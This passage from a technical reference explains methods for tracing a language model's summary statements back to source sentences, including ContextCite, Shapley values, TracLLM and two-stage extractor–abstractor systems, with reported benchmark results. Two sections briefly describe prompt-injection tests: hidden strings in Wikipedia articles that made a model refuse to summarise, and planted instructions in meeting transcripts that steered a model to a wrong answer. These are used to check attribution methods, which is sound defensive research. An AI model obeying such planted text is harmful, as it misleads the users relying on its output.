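The difference matters most when the summary is wrong. Suppose a report says that the county considered closing a bridge in March but decided against it, and the summary says that the county closed the bridge in March. A corroborative method should find no sentence in the report that supports this claim, while a contributive method should point to the sentence that the model misread. An editor can then see what went wrong.

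Even when a summary is correct, a source sentence can support a statement without having led the model to write it. If the model wrote a fact from memory, the source sentence that supports it gets a contributive score near zero, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues admit users may find unintuitive.

### From deleted sentences to scores

Suppose a language model has summarised a source of $d$ sentences and a developer wants to explain one statement $R$ in the summary. ContextCite goes through the source, keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, and gives the model what remains. The model does not write a new summary. Instead, the program records how probable the model now finds the original statement:

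$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{sentences kept by } v,\ \text{instruction},\ \text{summary so far}),$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the program kept sentence $j$ and 0 if it dropped it. After doing this for a few dozen random subsets, the program converts each probability to log-odds and looks for weights $w_j$ that predict them:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j .$$

The weight $w_j$ is the attribution score of sentence $j$. Log-odds suit a sum better than probabilities do, because a sum can easily go above 1 or below 0. To choose the weights, the program uses a method called LASSO, which minimises

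$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_{j} w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $y_i$ is the log-odds for subset $i$ and $n$ is the number of subsets. The second term penalises large weights and sets small ones to exactly zero. This fits what Cohen-Wang and colleagues observed, which is that most statements depend on only a handful of source sentences.

Take an invented source with four sentences:

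1. The bridge opened in 1931.
2. In March, inspectors found cracks in two of its supports.
3. The county will close the bridge on Monday.
4. Repairs should take eight months.

The summary says: "The bridge will close on Monday because of cracks in its supports." Suppose the program draws eight subsets and gets these results (the numbers are invented too):

| Sentences kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
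|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 2, 3 | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| 3, 4 | 0.27 | −1.0 |
| 1, 3 | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| 2, 4 | 0.12 | −2.0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.11 | −2.1 |
| 1, 4 | 0.0067 | −5.0 |
| none | 0.0061 | −5.1 |

With $\lambda = 0.03$, the weights are 0, 2.88, 3.88 and 0. Keeping sentence 3 therefore multiplies the odds of the statement by about 48, and keeping sentence 2 multiplies them by about 18. Without the penalty, sentence 4 would have had a weight of 0.1, and the weights of sentences 2 and 3 would have been slightly larger.

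The weights look like the contributions in an additive model, but they are only a post-hoc approximation of a much more complicated system and cover just one statement.

If a statement depends on $k$ of the $d$ source sentences, the number of subsets needed is roughly proportional to $k \log d$, so it grows slowly as the source gets longer. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, 32 subsets were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The method saves less computation on news. Their CNN and Daily Mail stories averaged 32 sentences, so removing each sentence once would have taken about as much computation as using 32 subsets.

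In a summary of a story about an online betting firm, Llama-3-70B wrote that the firm had deals with two football clubs, that its licence had been suspended and that its website was offline. The four source sentences with the highest scores cover everything in this statement: one about the deals (26.3), one about the licence (20.8), another about the deals (11.0) and one about the website (8.0).

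### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by treating them as predictions about further deletions. The *top-k log-probability drop* removes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences and measures how much less probable the statement becomes:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid \text{full source}) - \log p(R \mid \text{source without the top } k).$$

This is the comprehensiveness measure, applied to a fixed number of sentences. In the bridge example, the drop is 4.9 when sentences 2 and 3 are removed and 0.01 when sentences 1 and 4 are removed.

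The *linear datamodeling score* checks all the scores instead of only the highest. It draws new random subsets $v_1, \dots, v_m$, adds up the scores of the sentences kept in each, and compares the ranking by these sums with the ranking by actual probability:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{w \cdot v_1, \dots, w \cdot v_m\}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. For the bridge, the scores add up to 6.76 for sentences 2 and 3 and to 3.88 for sentences 1 and 3, so the statement should be more probable given the former pair. It is, at 0.87 against 0.25.

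Like comprehensiveness, both tests favour methods that work by deletion. The linear datamodeling score uses the same kind of documents that ContextCite learns from, with about half the sentences removed. A high score shows that a method predicts the effects of deletions well, which is a narrower achievement than explaining how the model processes an intact article.

### How well it worked

The main experiment used two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Two datasets contained questions about Wikipedia text. The third contained CNN and Daily Mail stories, which the models summarised in up to three sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the sources for each output sentence separately and compared ContextCite with four other methods: removing one source sentence at a time, adding up attention weights, measuring gradients,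 and comparing the meaning of the source sentence with that of the output.

With only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives, and using more subsets improved it further. It also beat them in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A developer who had checked attention on the first model and then relied on it for the second would have been misled, and the heat maps would not have shown the problem.

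To test whether ContextCite's scores could expose an attack, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid strings of characters in Wikipedia articles that made Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. The hidden string got the highest score in 85% of the successful attacks, though there were only 22. In an article about Tupper Lake, New York, the highest score went instead to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise this article even without the hidden string. The scores had identified the real reason for the refusal, which the researchers had not planted or expected.

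*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often the sentences that influenced a statement also support it. ContextCite selected source sentences for each statement in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of long government reports, and GPT-4o judged whether those sentences supported the statement. With 32 subsets, precision was 88.8, so most of the selected sentences supported the statement. Recall was 67.1, so the selection often left part of the statement without support. With 256 subsets, precision rose to 93.5 and recall to 69.1.

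For source links, then, influence is a good guide but an incomplete one. A model trained to cite its sources did better, scoring 84.5 on the measure that combines precision and recall, against 75.6 for ContextCite with 32 subsets and 78.8 with 256. Chuang and colleagues then used deletion to improve that model's citations. For each statement $r$, the model proposed ten sets of cited sentences $E$, and they kept the set with the highest value of

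$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid \text{source without } E).$$

This method rewards a citation if the cited text is enough to produce the statement and removing that text makes the statement improbable. It raised the score from 84.5 to 89.3 without human labels.

### LIME, Shapley values and repeated facts

ContextCite closely resembles LIME. The main difference is that LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original text, so its explanation is meant to hold only for small changes, while ContextCite weights all subsets equally.

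*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a summary, they put the source sentences in a random order, add them one by one, and record how much each addition raises the probability of the statement. The Shapley value of sentence $i$ is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A)\big],$$

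where $N$ is the set of all $n$ sentences and $f(A)$ is the probability of the statement given the sentences in $A$. The values add up exactly to the difference between having the whole source and having none of it. But an exact calculation needs every subset, and an article with 32 sentences has over four billion.

Programs therefore estimate the values. Kernel SHAP does this by running LIME with special weights. With ten sentences, a subset that keeps nine counts 70 times as much as one that keeps five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing the sentences Kernel SHAP ranked highest produced smaller drops than removing those ContextCite ranked highest, particularly when the number of subsets was small.

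Shapley values have an advantage when a source repeats itself. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.9 if at least one copy of some fact is present, and 0.1 otherwise. Each copy would then receive these scores:

| Copies of the fact | Removing one copy | Linear fit to random subsets | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
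| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Removing one copy of a sentence has no effect as long as another remains. Dropping half the sentences at random helps, because some subsets leave out all the other copies. But the chance of this halves with each further copy, and a LASSO penalty may then set the copy's small weight to zero. Shapley values divide the credit equally among the copies, so they shrink more slowly. To keep the comparison simple, the linear fit here is to probabilities.

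The betting story reported the football deals in two sentences, which split the credit unevenly, with scores of 26.3 and 11.0. This splitting could be a much bigger problem in a set of ten articles about the same event. Writers tend to repeat what matters, so the central fact may appear ten times, and each copy could score lower than a detail that appears once.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many sentences carry the same information. They suggest holding back a few subsets and computing the linear datamodeling score for the individual statement. This would show a user when to distrust the weights, but it would not improve the fit.

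### Longer sources and single words

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce the computation needed for sources of ten thousand words or more. It divides the source into a few groups of passages and scores each group as a unit. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the halves, and repeats this until every remaining group is a single passage. It also runs several scoring methods and takes the highest score each passage receives. When it averages over random orders, it uses only the largest fifth of the rises, on the grounds that the others mostly add noise. The scores therefore no longer add up as true Shapley values do.

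In one test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to summarise a particular point from meeting transcripts. They inserted in five places an instruction to give a certain wrong answer, then checked whether each method could find the passages responsible.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.19 | 0.15 | 182 |
| Asking the model to cite passages | 0.21 | 0.16 | 3 |
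| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.79 | 0.62 | 418 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.90 | 0.70 | 362 |
| TracLLM | 0.98 | 0.77 | 359 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1,703 |
| Trying each passage alone | 0.98 | 0.77 | 4 |

Removing one passage at a time failed, as one would expect with five copies of the same instruction. TracLLM did as well as the long Shapley calculation in about a fifth of the time. (A recall of 0.77 was close to the maximum, because each method could name only five passages and some of the inserted instructions were split across two.)

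The method in the last row gives the model one passage at a time and checks which of them makes the answer probable. It worked as well as the more elaborate methods and took four seconds, but it fails when the output depends on two passages together. When Wang and colleagues tested this on question answering by splitting the trick between two passages, recall fell to 0.14, against 0.95 for TracLLM. Summaries often combine facts from different places, so the simple method would be risky for them.

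These figures come from a search for planted text, which is easier than tracing an ordinary summary to its sources. A planted instruction has a large effect on one short answer, but a sentence in a meeting summary may depend slightly on each of a dozen remarks. Nobody can say which remarks are the correct ones, so precision and recall can't be calculated and only the deletion tests can be used.

A score for a whole sentence can be too coarse for users who want to check one name or number. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for single words or parts of words. It replaces the language model with a simple stand-in to make an exact calculation practical. For each word in the source, the stand-in stores a vector that represents the text just before that word. To explain a word in the summary, the stand-in finds the places in the source where the preceding text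 is most similar to the text before the summary word, then checks whether the same word comes next.

On 1,000 CNN and Daily Mail stories, Xiao and colleagues summed these values by sentence and measured the drop in log-probability. The figures can be compared with each other but not with the scores in the betting example.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 subsets | 1.38 | 1.48 |
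| TokenShapley | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 8 subsets | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of the model's internal vectors | 0.72 | 0.30 |

TokenShapley did quite well for a method that deletes nothing from the model's input, and Xiao and colleagues point out that this measure favours ContextCite. But TokenShapley's values describe the stand-in rather than the model itself. A source word can get a positive value only if it is identical to the summary word, so "shut" in the article gets none if the summary uses "closed". The method is therefore better suited to names and figures than to paraphrase.

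### Models reached only through their outputs

All the deletion methods described so far need the probability of a fixed text. Many commercial services return only the text their model writes, so an outsider can't find out how likely the model was to write a different text.

Wang and colleagues have the model write a new output from each shortened source and measure its word overlap with the original output. With GPT-4o-mini, this found planted instructions as well as the probabilities did with open models (a recall of 0.90, against 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B). It should work less well for ordinary summaries, because the model may word two summaries of the same article differently, and the low overlap would look like an effect of the deletion.

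In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (August 2026), Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues instead train a surrogate for the closed model. They collect about 20,000 of the closed model's responses and train the surrogate to distinguish real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to choose a small set of prompt sentences, so that the surrogate rates the chosen sentences as compatible with a given output sentence and the remaining ones as incompatible as possible. Once trained, the second network can explain an output without querying the closed model again.

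They did not test it on summaries of documents. The nearest task was writing short biographies from a list of facts. To test an explanation, they had the model write one biography from the selected facts alone and another from all the remaining facts, and measured how much better the output sentence survived in the former. A positive gap is good. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B:

| How the facts were selected | Judged by meaning | Judged by similarity | Judged by probability |
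|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using outputs only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching strings of words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama about its own output | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

On two of the three measures, plain string matching beat the trained networks by a wide margin. Rezaee and colleagues reply that those measures favour methods based on shared wording, and they treat the judgement by meaning as the standard. Their point is fair for biographies that repeat the listed facts almost word for word. But the judgement by meaning also has a weakness, because the model that makes it has to choose between "implied" and "contradicted" even when the new biography leaves the fact out and so does neither.

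LIME did better on all three measures, but it needs 1,000 queries for each prompt, so the trained networks take fewer queries overall after 20 prompts. The networks might suit a company that runs one kind of summary thousands of times, while an auditor with a few doubtful summaries would do better with LIME. The networks are also specific to the task they were trained on, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as an attribution of observed outputs, not a causal model. Since the surrogate learns mainly which sentences tend to go together, its scores may be closer to corroborative attribution than to contributive attribution.

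The easiest approach is to ask the model which facts it used, but the row for Llama's own account shows that this was hardly better than choosing at random on two measures.

### What cutting up a document does to it

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and then "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The sentence about Charlie may therefore receive a score for a statement about San Francisco, even though it only identifies who "he" is.

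The more sentences the program deletes, the less the text resembles the model's usual input. Deleting one sentence at a time keeps the text nearly normal, but when two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one can leave the summary unchanged, so neither appears to matter. No choice of which subsets to delete therefore avoids both problems.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that one could replace the sentence with a placeholder, although most models have never learned what such a placeholder means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, Steerling-8B. This model learned language by restoring words hidden behind a mask, so it has a learned representation of "no information at this position". A developer who masks a sentence is therefore giving the model a kind of input it was trained on.

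This is a good reply for models built this way, though the training hid random words rather than whole sentences. It doesn't help with models that lack such training. Steerling-8B is also somewhat less capable, scoring within about 10% of similar-sized open models on standard benchmarks, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

Another difficulty is that ContextCite leaves the earlier part of the summary in place when it scores a statement. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The source sentence with the birth year will score highly for the first statement and perhaps not at all for the second, because the model can work out the age from what it has just written, even though the age still depends indirectly on the source. This problem may be worse for models that reason at length before they answer, since their notes can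 restate much of the source. If the developer holds those notes fixed, deleting the source sentence may change little.

### Why the sentence mattered, and why another is missing

A high score shows that a sentence mattered but not which of its properties did. To test whether the model prefers sentences near the top, the developer would still have to move the sentence and compare the summaries.

The scores also don't explain why a summary leaves something out. A resident might care more about the eight months of repairs than about the cracks, but the repair sentence's score of zero shows only that the statement about the closure doesn't depend on it. ContextCite could also score the source sentences for a statement the model didn't write, such as "Repairs will take eight months", because the model assigns a probability to any text. Those scores would show which sentence makes that statement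 likely, presumably the fourth, but not why the model wrote about the cracks instead.

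## Systems that select evidence first and write the summary from it

Deletion methods try to work out afterwards which parts of a source a summary depended on. A developer can settle part of that question in advance by splitting the summariser into two stages. The first, the extractor, picks passages, usually called evidence, from the source. The second, the abstractor, receives only this evidence and writes the summary in new wording. Everything in the summary must then come from the evidence or from what the abstractor learned in training.

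### Training the selection with a budget

*EASE* (Li, Einolghozati and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind from Facebook. It trains the extractor and abstractor together, so the extractor learns to pick whatever helps the abstractor reproduce the human summary. Some earlier two-stage systems trained the extractor separately, on oracle labels.

With no other pressure, the extractor would simply pass on the whole article. EASE therefore starts from a principle called the *information bottleneck*. If $x$ is the source, $z$ the evidence and $y$ the summary, training should minimise

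$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. The first term is small when the evidence keeps little of the source. The second is large when the evidence says a lot about what belongs in the summary, and $\beta$ sets how much the second counts against the first.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real articles, so EASE minimises a substitute:

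$$-\log q(y \mid m \odot x) \;+\; \beta \sum_j \Big[\, p_j \log\frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1-p_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi} \Big].$$

Here $m$ is a mask that hides the unselected parts of the source, and $q$ is the probability that the abstractor gives to the human summary. The extractor selects part $j$ with probability $p_j$, and $\pi$ is the budget, the share of the source that should get through. (In this version $\beta$ multiplies the penalty for passing on too much, not the reward for being informative.)

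With a budget of 0.3, the bracket is zero for a sentence that the extractor selects with probability 0.3. It is 0.20 for a probability of 0.05 and 0.79 for a probability of 0.9. The bracket thus penalises every firm decision, and firm inclusion most of all. The benefit of firmly including a sentence outweighs the penalty only if the sentence makes the human summary much more probable. After training, the program applies the budget strictly and keeps the highest-scoring share $\pi$ of the source.

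The abstractor has to read the selected text afresh, because the extractor's vectors also carry information from the hidden sentences.

### What the restriction cost

EASE's two stages are built from BART, so BART reading the whole article is the natural comparison. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| System | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| BART, whole article | 44.16 | 45.14 |
| EASE, half of the sentences | 43.98 | 41.82 |
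| EASE, half of the words | 43.96 | 42.70 |

On CNN and Daily Mail, hiding half the article barely lowered the score, and limiting the system to 30% of the sentences lowered it only to 43.38. The score fell much more on XSum, whose summaries follow the article's wording less closely.

Li and colleagues also tested the abstractor with only three sentences as input. It scored 41.37 with the extractor's top three, 40.84 with the first three in the article and 31.46 with three random ones. The extractor had clearly learned something about which sentences to select, but on news its choices scored only half a point higher than the first three sentences.

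People then rated summaries of 200 articles from 1 to 5. For agreement with the source, the sentence-level version of EASE scored 4.86 and BART 4.89. For covering the key points, EASE scored 3.80 and BART 4.13, so the restriction led to omissions more than errors. The word-level version did better on key points (4.16) but worse on agreement with the source (4.77), because it passes scattered keywords to the abstractor, which sometimes added unsupported details to connect them.

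The raters also scored the evidence, giving the extractor's top three sentences 4.45 and the article's first three sentences 4.38. These scores show little about how well the evidence explains the summary, because the raters were asked whether the sentences were the most important in the article, not whether they accounted for the summary. The raters also never saw most of the evidence, since the abstractor had received half the article, or about 14 sentences of a typical 27-sentence story. Li and colleagues argue that being able to click through to the source makes up for slightly worse summaries, but a reader who did so would find about half the article highlighted.

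### What a hidden sentence can still do

As with Belila and colleagues' system, a developer can tell which stage dropped a fact by checking whether the selected evidence contains it. No post-hoc explanation can identify the stage with the same certainty.

The hidden sentences may still have affected the summary. The extractor processed all of them before making its selection, so deleting an unselected sentence could change which others it selects. Its selections are also as hard to explain as those of any other neural extractor. With 14 sentences of evidence, finding out which one led to a particular statement still takes a method like ContextCite.

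The abstractor can also write a poor summary from good evidence. In one of EASE's published examples, the summary of a story about illness aboard the *Celebrity Infinity* reports how many of "the ship's 2,117 passengers" fell ill but doesn't name the ship.

### Selection scores that a user can adjust

One way to make the first stage more readable is to build its score from named terms, as SummaRuNNer did. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Explainable Selection to Control Abstractive Summarization*, extended that formula to pairs of sentences in a system called ESCA. For sentences $i$ and $j$ it computes

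$$q_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{W_c h_i}_{\text{informativeness}} + \underbrace{h_i^{\top} W_r d}_{\text{relevance}} + \underbrace{h_i^{\top} W_s h_j - h_i^{\top} W_n \tanh(a_i)}_{\text{novelty}} + b\Big),$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the sentences' vectors, $d$ represents the document and $a_i$ the summary so far. An article of 50 sentences gives a matrix of 2,500 such numbers, which ESCA can draw as a heat map. A weighted sum of each row gives the sentence's overall score.

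ESCA lets the user set a minimum for novelty or relevance. It changes every entry below the minimum to zero and recalculates the scores without retraining. For a story about police breaking up a rave in Sydney, a minimum relevance of 0.5 produced a summary that included the time and place, the use of capsicum spray and an arrest, none of which the ordinary summary mentioned. The new summary was also one sentence longer, which makes it easier to cover more.

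The thresholds had much less effect across many articles. Wang and colleagues tested them against special reference summaries, for example by adding sentences from further down the article to reward novelty. The best novelty threshold raised ROUGE-1 from 44.78 to 45.66. When headlines were added to the references to test relevance, the relevance threshold raised ROUGE-1 from 41.35 to 41.52. People also picked the best and worst summaries of 20 articles, which gave scores from −1 to 1. The novelty threshold raised the novelty score from 0.03 to 0.10 and lowered the informativeness score from 0.10 to 0.05. With so few articles, either change could easily be noise.

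As in SummaRuNNer, training does not ensure that a term measures what its name suggests. Wang and colleagues note that their novelty value tends to fall as the article goes on, yet in their heat maps, requiring more novelty moved the emphasis away from the opening sentences. A user would have trouble predicting this from the term's name or formula.

ESCA also lacks the guarantee that EASE offers, because the second stage still sees the whole input. The sentence scores only adjust its attention. If the second stage gives word $n$ the weight $\alpha_n$, and the word's sentence has the score $c$, the new weight is proportional to

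$$\alpha_n (1 + p\,c),$$

with $p$ between 0 and 1. Take two words with equal weights, and let $p$ be 0.5. If one sentence scores 0.8 and the other 0, the words end up with weights in the ratio 1.4 to 1. The word from the sentence with no score keeps 42% of the attention that the two share, so a fact from that sentence can easily reach the summary.

### A tree for each summary sentence

EASE shows what went into the second stage but not what happened there. In *Summarization Programs*, Saha, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to make that stage visible too. Their system writes each summary sentence in small steps, using three operations. Compression shortens a sentence, paraphrase rewords it, and fusion merges two sentences into one. A separate neural network carries out each operation. All three networks take in and produce text, so a person can read every intermediate result. The steps form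 a tree, with source sentences at the bottom and the summary sentence at the top.

Suppose one source sentence says that inspectors found cracks in a bridge and another says that the county will close it on Monday. If the summary says that the bridge will close because of the cracks, the tree shows that fusing the two sentences introduced the causal link.

To train such a system, Saha and colleagues needed trees for existing human summaries, but none existed. They therefore used a search program that took the four source sentences sharing the most words with the human summary. For each summary sentence, the program tried out operations on these four and kept the results that came closer to the human wording. The rebuilt summaries scored 40.1 on ROUGE-2, against 20.0 for the original source sentences, so the operations can evidently produce something close to what people write. The scores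 don't show whether people worked that way, because the search selected only for overlap with the finished text.

A second model was then trained to write trees for new articles. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories scored 37.2 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44.2 for BART. This version relied on MatchSum, a black-box neural extractor, to choose the source sentences, so the tree shows only the steps after selection. When a single model both chose the sentences and wrote the tree, the ROUGE-1 score was about the same, and the reasons for the selection were no easier to read.

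Two experts checked 107 operations to see whether each did what its name says and whether its output followed from its input:

| Operation | Did what its name says | Output not supported by input |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 98% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 90% | 4% |
| Fusion | 80% | 20% |

Fusion was the least reliable operation but also the most important, since leaving it out of the search lowered ROUGE-2 from 40.1 to 31.3. It sometimes used only one of its two inputs, in which case the tree shows a source sentence that contributed nothing as part of the summary's origin.

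Saha and colleagues also tested whether the trees help people predict the system. Three of the researchers tried to write the tree behind each of 31 summaries, then studied ten of the model's trees and tried the same 31 again. The summaries produced by running their trees matched the model's with a ROUGE-2 of 62.8 before they studied the model's trees and 66.8 after. The match improved in 61% of cases and declined in 10%. Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a system is much better than asking whether they like the explanation. But these participants had built the system, and some of the gain may come from trying the same items twice.

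### Copied sentences that mislead

A system could avoid the problems with fusion by copying its evidence word for word, but Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) found in *Extractive is not Faithful* that copied summaries can still be unfaithful. They use "faithful" to mean roughly what this reference calls accurate, though they also count misleading impressions as unfaithful. They had 16 extractive systems each summarise the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, then checked the 1,600 summaries for five kinds of problem.

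| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "That's why" an army team will clean Everest follows a sentence about climbers who fail to reach the top |
| Such a word has no clear reference | 15.4% | "its" customers could be a gas company's or the regulator's |
| A linking word or fragment joins the wrong statements | 1.1% | More than 200 climbers seem to have died cleaning up trash |
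| A linking word or fragment lacks its other half | 10.7% | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" |
| The summary misleads in some other way | 4.9% | See the steak contest below |

In the Everest article, the sentence before "That's why" says that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash. The extractor skipped it, so the summary gives an absurd reason for the expedition. In the steak contest, a 124-pound woman easily beat teams of football players and wrestlers. The summary introduces the big men, says that the contest wasn't close and mentions 13 pounds of steak, but it leaves out the woman, so a reader would conclude that the men had won.

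At least one problem turned up in 30.3% of the summaries. Only the problems in the first and third rows involve a claim that the source doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5% of the summaries. The other problems leave the reader uncertain or misled. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found unsupported content in about 30% of the abstractive summaries of the time, so copying was still much less likely to introduce unsupported content.

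Two of the 16 systems were oracles rather than real summarisers. One output the sentences marked by oracle labels, and the other output the marked fragments. Together they produced an eighth of the summaries but 29% of the problems. The sentence oracle averaged 0.63 problems per summary, compared with 0.22 for MatchSum and 0.05 for the lead baseline. Oracles often take single sentences from the middle of an article without the text needed to understand them, whereas the first three sentences, which the lead baseline uses, usually belong together. An extractor trained on oracle labels therefore learns from examples that have this fault more often than its own output does.

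Every sentence in these summaries appears word for word in its source article, so each could have a perfect source link and would pass Rashkin and colleagues' "According to" test if read in its original context. The false claim about Everest comes from putting two sentences together, and neither link points to it. A reader who followed the second link and read the line above would spot that mistake, but for the steak contest the reader would have to discover that somebody is missing.

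Automatic checks didn't help much. FactCC, a program for detecting unsupported claims, was trained on examples in which every source sentence counted as correct. Its scores correlated at only 0.11 with the number of problems people found. A measure that Zhang and colleagues designed to detect stray pronouns, stray linking words and a shift in tone reached 0.54, but it still missed more than half of the wrong references.

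Two-stage systems have a different form of this problem. An abstractor that receives "That's why" without the preceding sentence has to leave out the reason or fill it in without evidence. EASE's summaries were almost as consistent with their sources as BART's, so wrongly filled-in reasons were probably rare when the abstractor received half the article. They should become more common when it receives less.

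### Evidence marked by people

The remarks that answer a question about a meeting may be scattered over an hour of talk, so a separate search for evidence is attractive. *QMSum* (2021) introduced a collection of meeting transcripts with questions about them, and a two-stage method that first locates the relevant passages and then summarises them. According to *QontSum* (2023), the collection has 1,808 summaries from 232 meetings, and the reference summaries come with highlighted spans of the transcript. The transcripts average about 9,000 tokens and the summaries 70, so the highlights save a great deal of reading. Dhaini and colleagues found only one dataset with human-marked explanations, ExplainMeetSum (2023), which is also about meetings.

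Such marks could replace oracle labels in training an extractor, but they can't show which remarks a system actually used.

### Highlights that a model plans for itself

A single language model can list the important sentences and then write the summary from that list. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, using 300 government reports and the meeting transcripts. They compared the model's planned highlights with those ContextCite found by attribution and those chosen by LexRank, a relative of TextRank that needs no training. Each method could supply up to 30 highlights.

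The table gives ROUGE-L and the percentage of the summary's individual claims that the source supported, according to GPT-4o-mini.

| Model and highlights | Reports: ROUGE-L | Reports: supported | Meetings: ROUGE-L | Meetings: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 45.49 | 78.80 | 21.99 | 71.62 |
| with LexRank | 45.93 | 77.13 | 22.53 | 70.93 |
| with ContextCite | 44.12 | 76.87 | 22.28 | 69.75 |
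| self-planned | 47.18 | 83.38 | 22.76 | 76.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 43.08 | 89.99 | 22.56 | 81.57 |
| with LexRank | 46.79 | 88.65 | 22.73 | 81.73 |
| with ContextCite | 46.60 | 88.34 | 23.38 | 79.42 |
| self-planned | 47.20 | 91.07 | 22.94 | 86.28 |

Self-planned highlights scored best in almost every comparison. With ContextCite's highlights, the share of supported claims was slightly lower than with no highlights, although on the reports they scored higher than no highlights on SummaC, a different measure of accuracy. Some of Qwen's gain in ROUGE on the reports may be due to length, because its self-planned summaries were 44% longer than its ordinary ones.

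ContextCite's scores show what influenced a summary that the model has already written. If the model chose that summary's content badly, the scores will be a poor plan for the next one even if they explain the first very well, so this result doesn't really count against ContextCite as an explanation. However, some of its highlights were useless, such as "Mm-hmm" and somebody's remark about going off to sit alone, both from a meeting about the design of a remote control. Finding the highlights for the reports with Qwen3-8B also took about ten hours on four processors, whereas planning and writing took at most an hour on two.

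The planned highlights may misstate the source, a drawback that the scores don't show. The prompt asks for key sentences from the document, but in the example from this meeting the model rewrote them. One highlight says that Marketing suggested a wind-up remote as an idea for kinetic energy. In the transcript excerpt, the designer mentions dynamos and the marketing person asks whether that means "a wind-up one". Du and colleagues see the rewriting as an advantage because it keeps track of who said what, but it also means that readers need a source link to check whether the evidence is accurate.

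The list also doesn't limit what the second stage can use. The model receives the whole document again, with an instruction to focus only on the highlights. For one report, LexRank's list was mostly headings such as "IDFC Operations". These can't supply the facts for a one-page summary, so the model presumably found them elsewhere in the report.

Planning doesn't always help, either. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 copy out the most important sentences and then write a summary from them, again with the document still in view. Two raters scored the results from 1 to 5:

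| Method | Completeness | Conciseness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.82 | 4.03 | 4.22 |
| Extract first, then write | 2.77 | 4.42 | 3.98 |

A summary of instructions for cutting vegetables into thin sticks left out the step of cutting the sticks. The system may have selected too few sentences. Yuan and Zhang allowed at most 14, regardless of document length, and completeness suffered most on scientific papers, the longest texts the raters saw. These problems barely affected the scores from a language model used as a judge, which gave the extract-first summaries an average of 4.99 for accuracy and 4.68 for completeness.

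## Legal editors checking summaries with highlighted source text

Source links, heat maps and lists of evidence are meant to help people check a summary, but finding out whether they do requires an experiment with people. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, ran a small experiment at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information. Dhaini and colleagues counted this study of two legal editors in their survey, and later papers on legal AI cite it as evidence that highlighting helps professionals.

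### Two kinds of blue highlight

The editors are trained lawyers who collect new court cases and write a short summary of what each plaintiff alleges. A case can run from 10 to 100 pages. By the time of the study, a program was writing the first draft for the editors to correct, but they still had to go through the whole case to check the draft.

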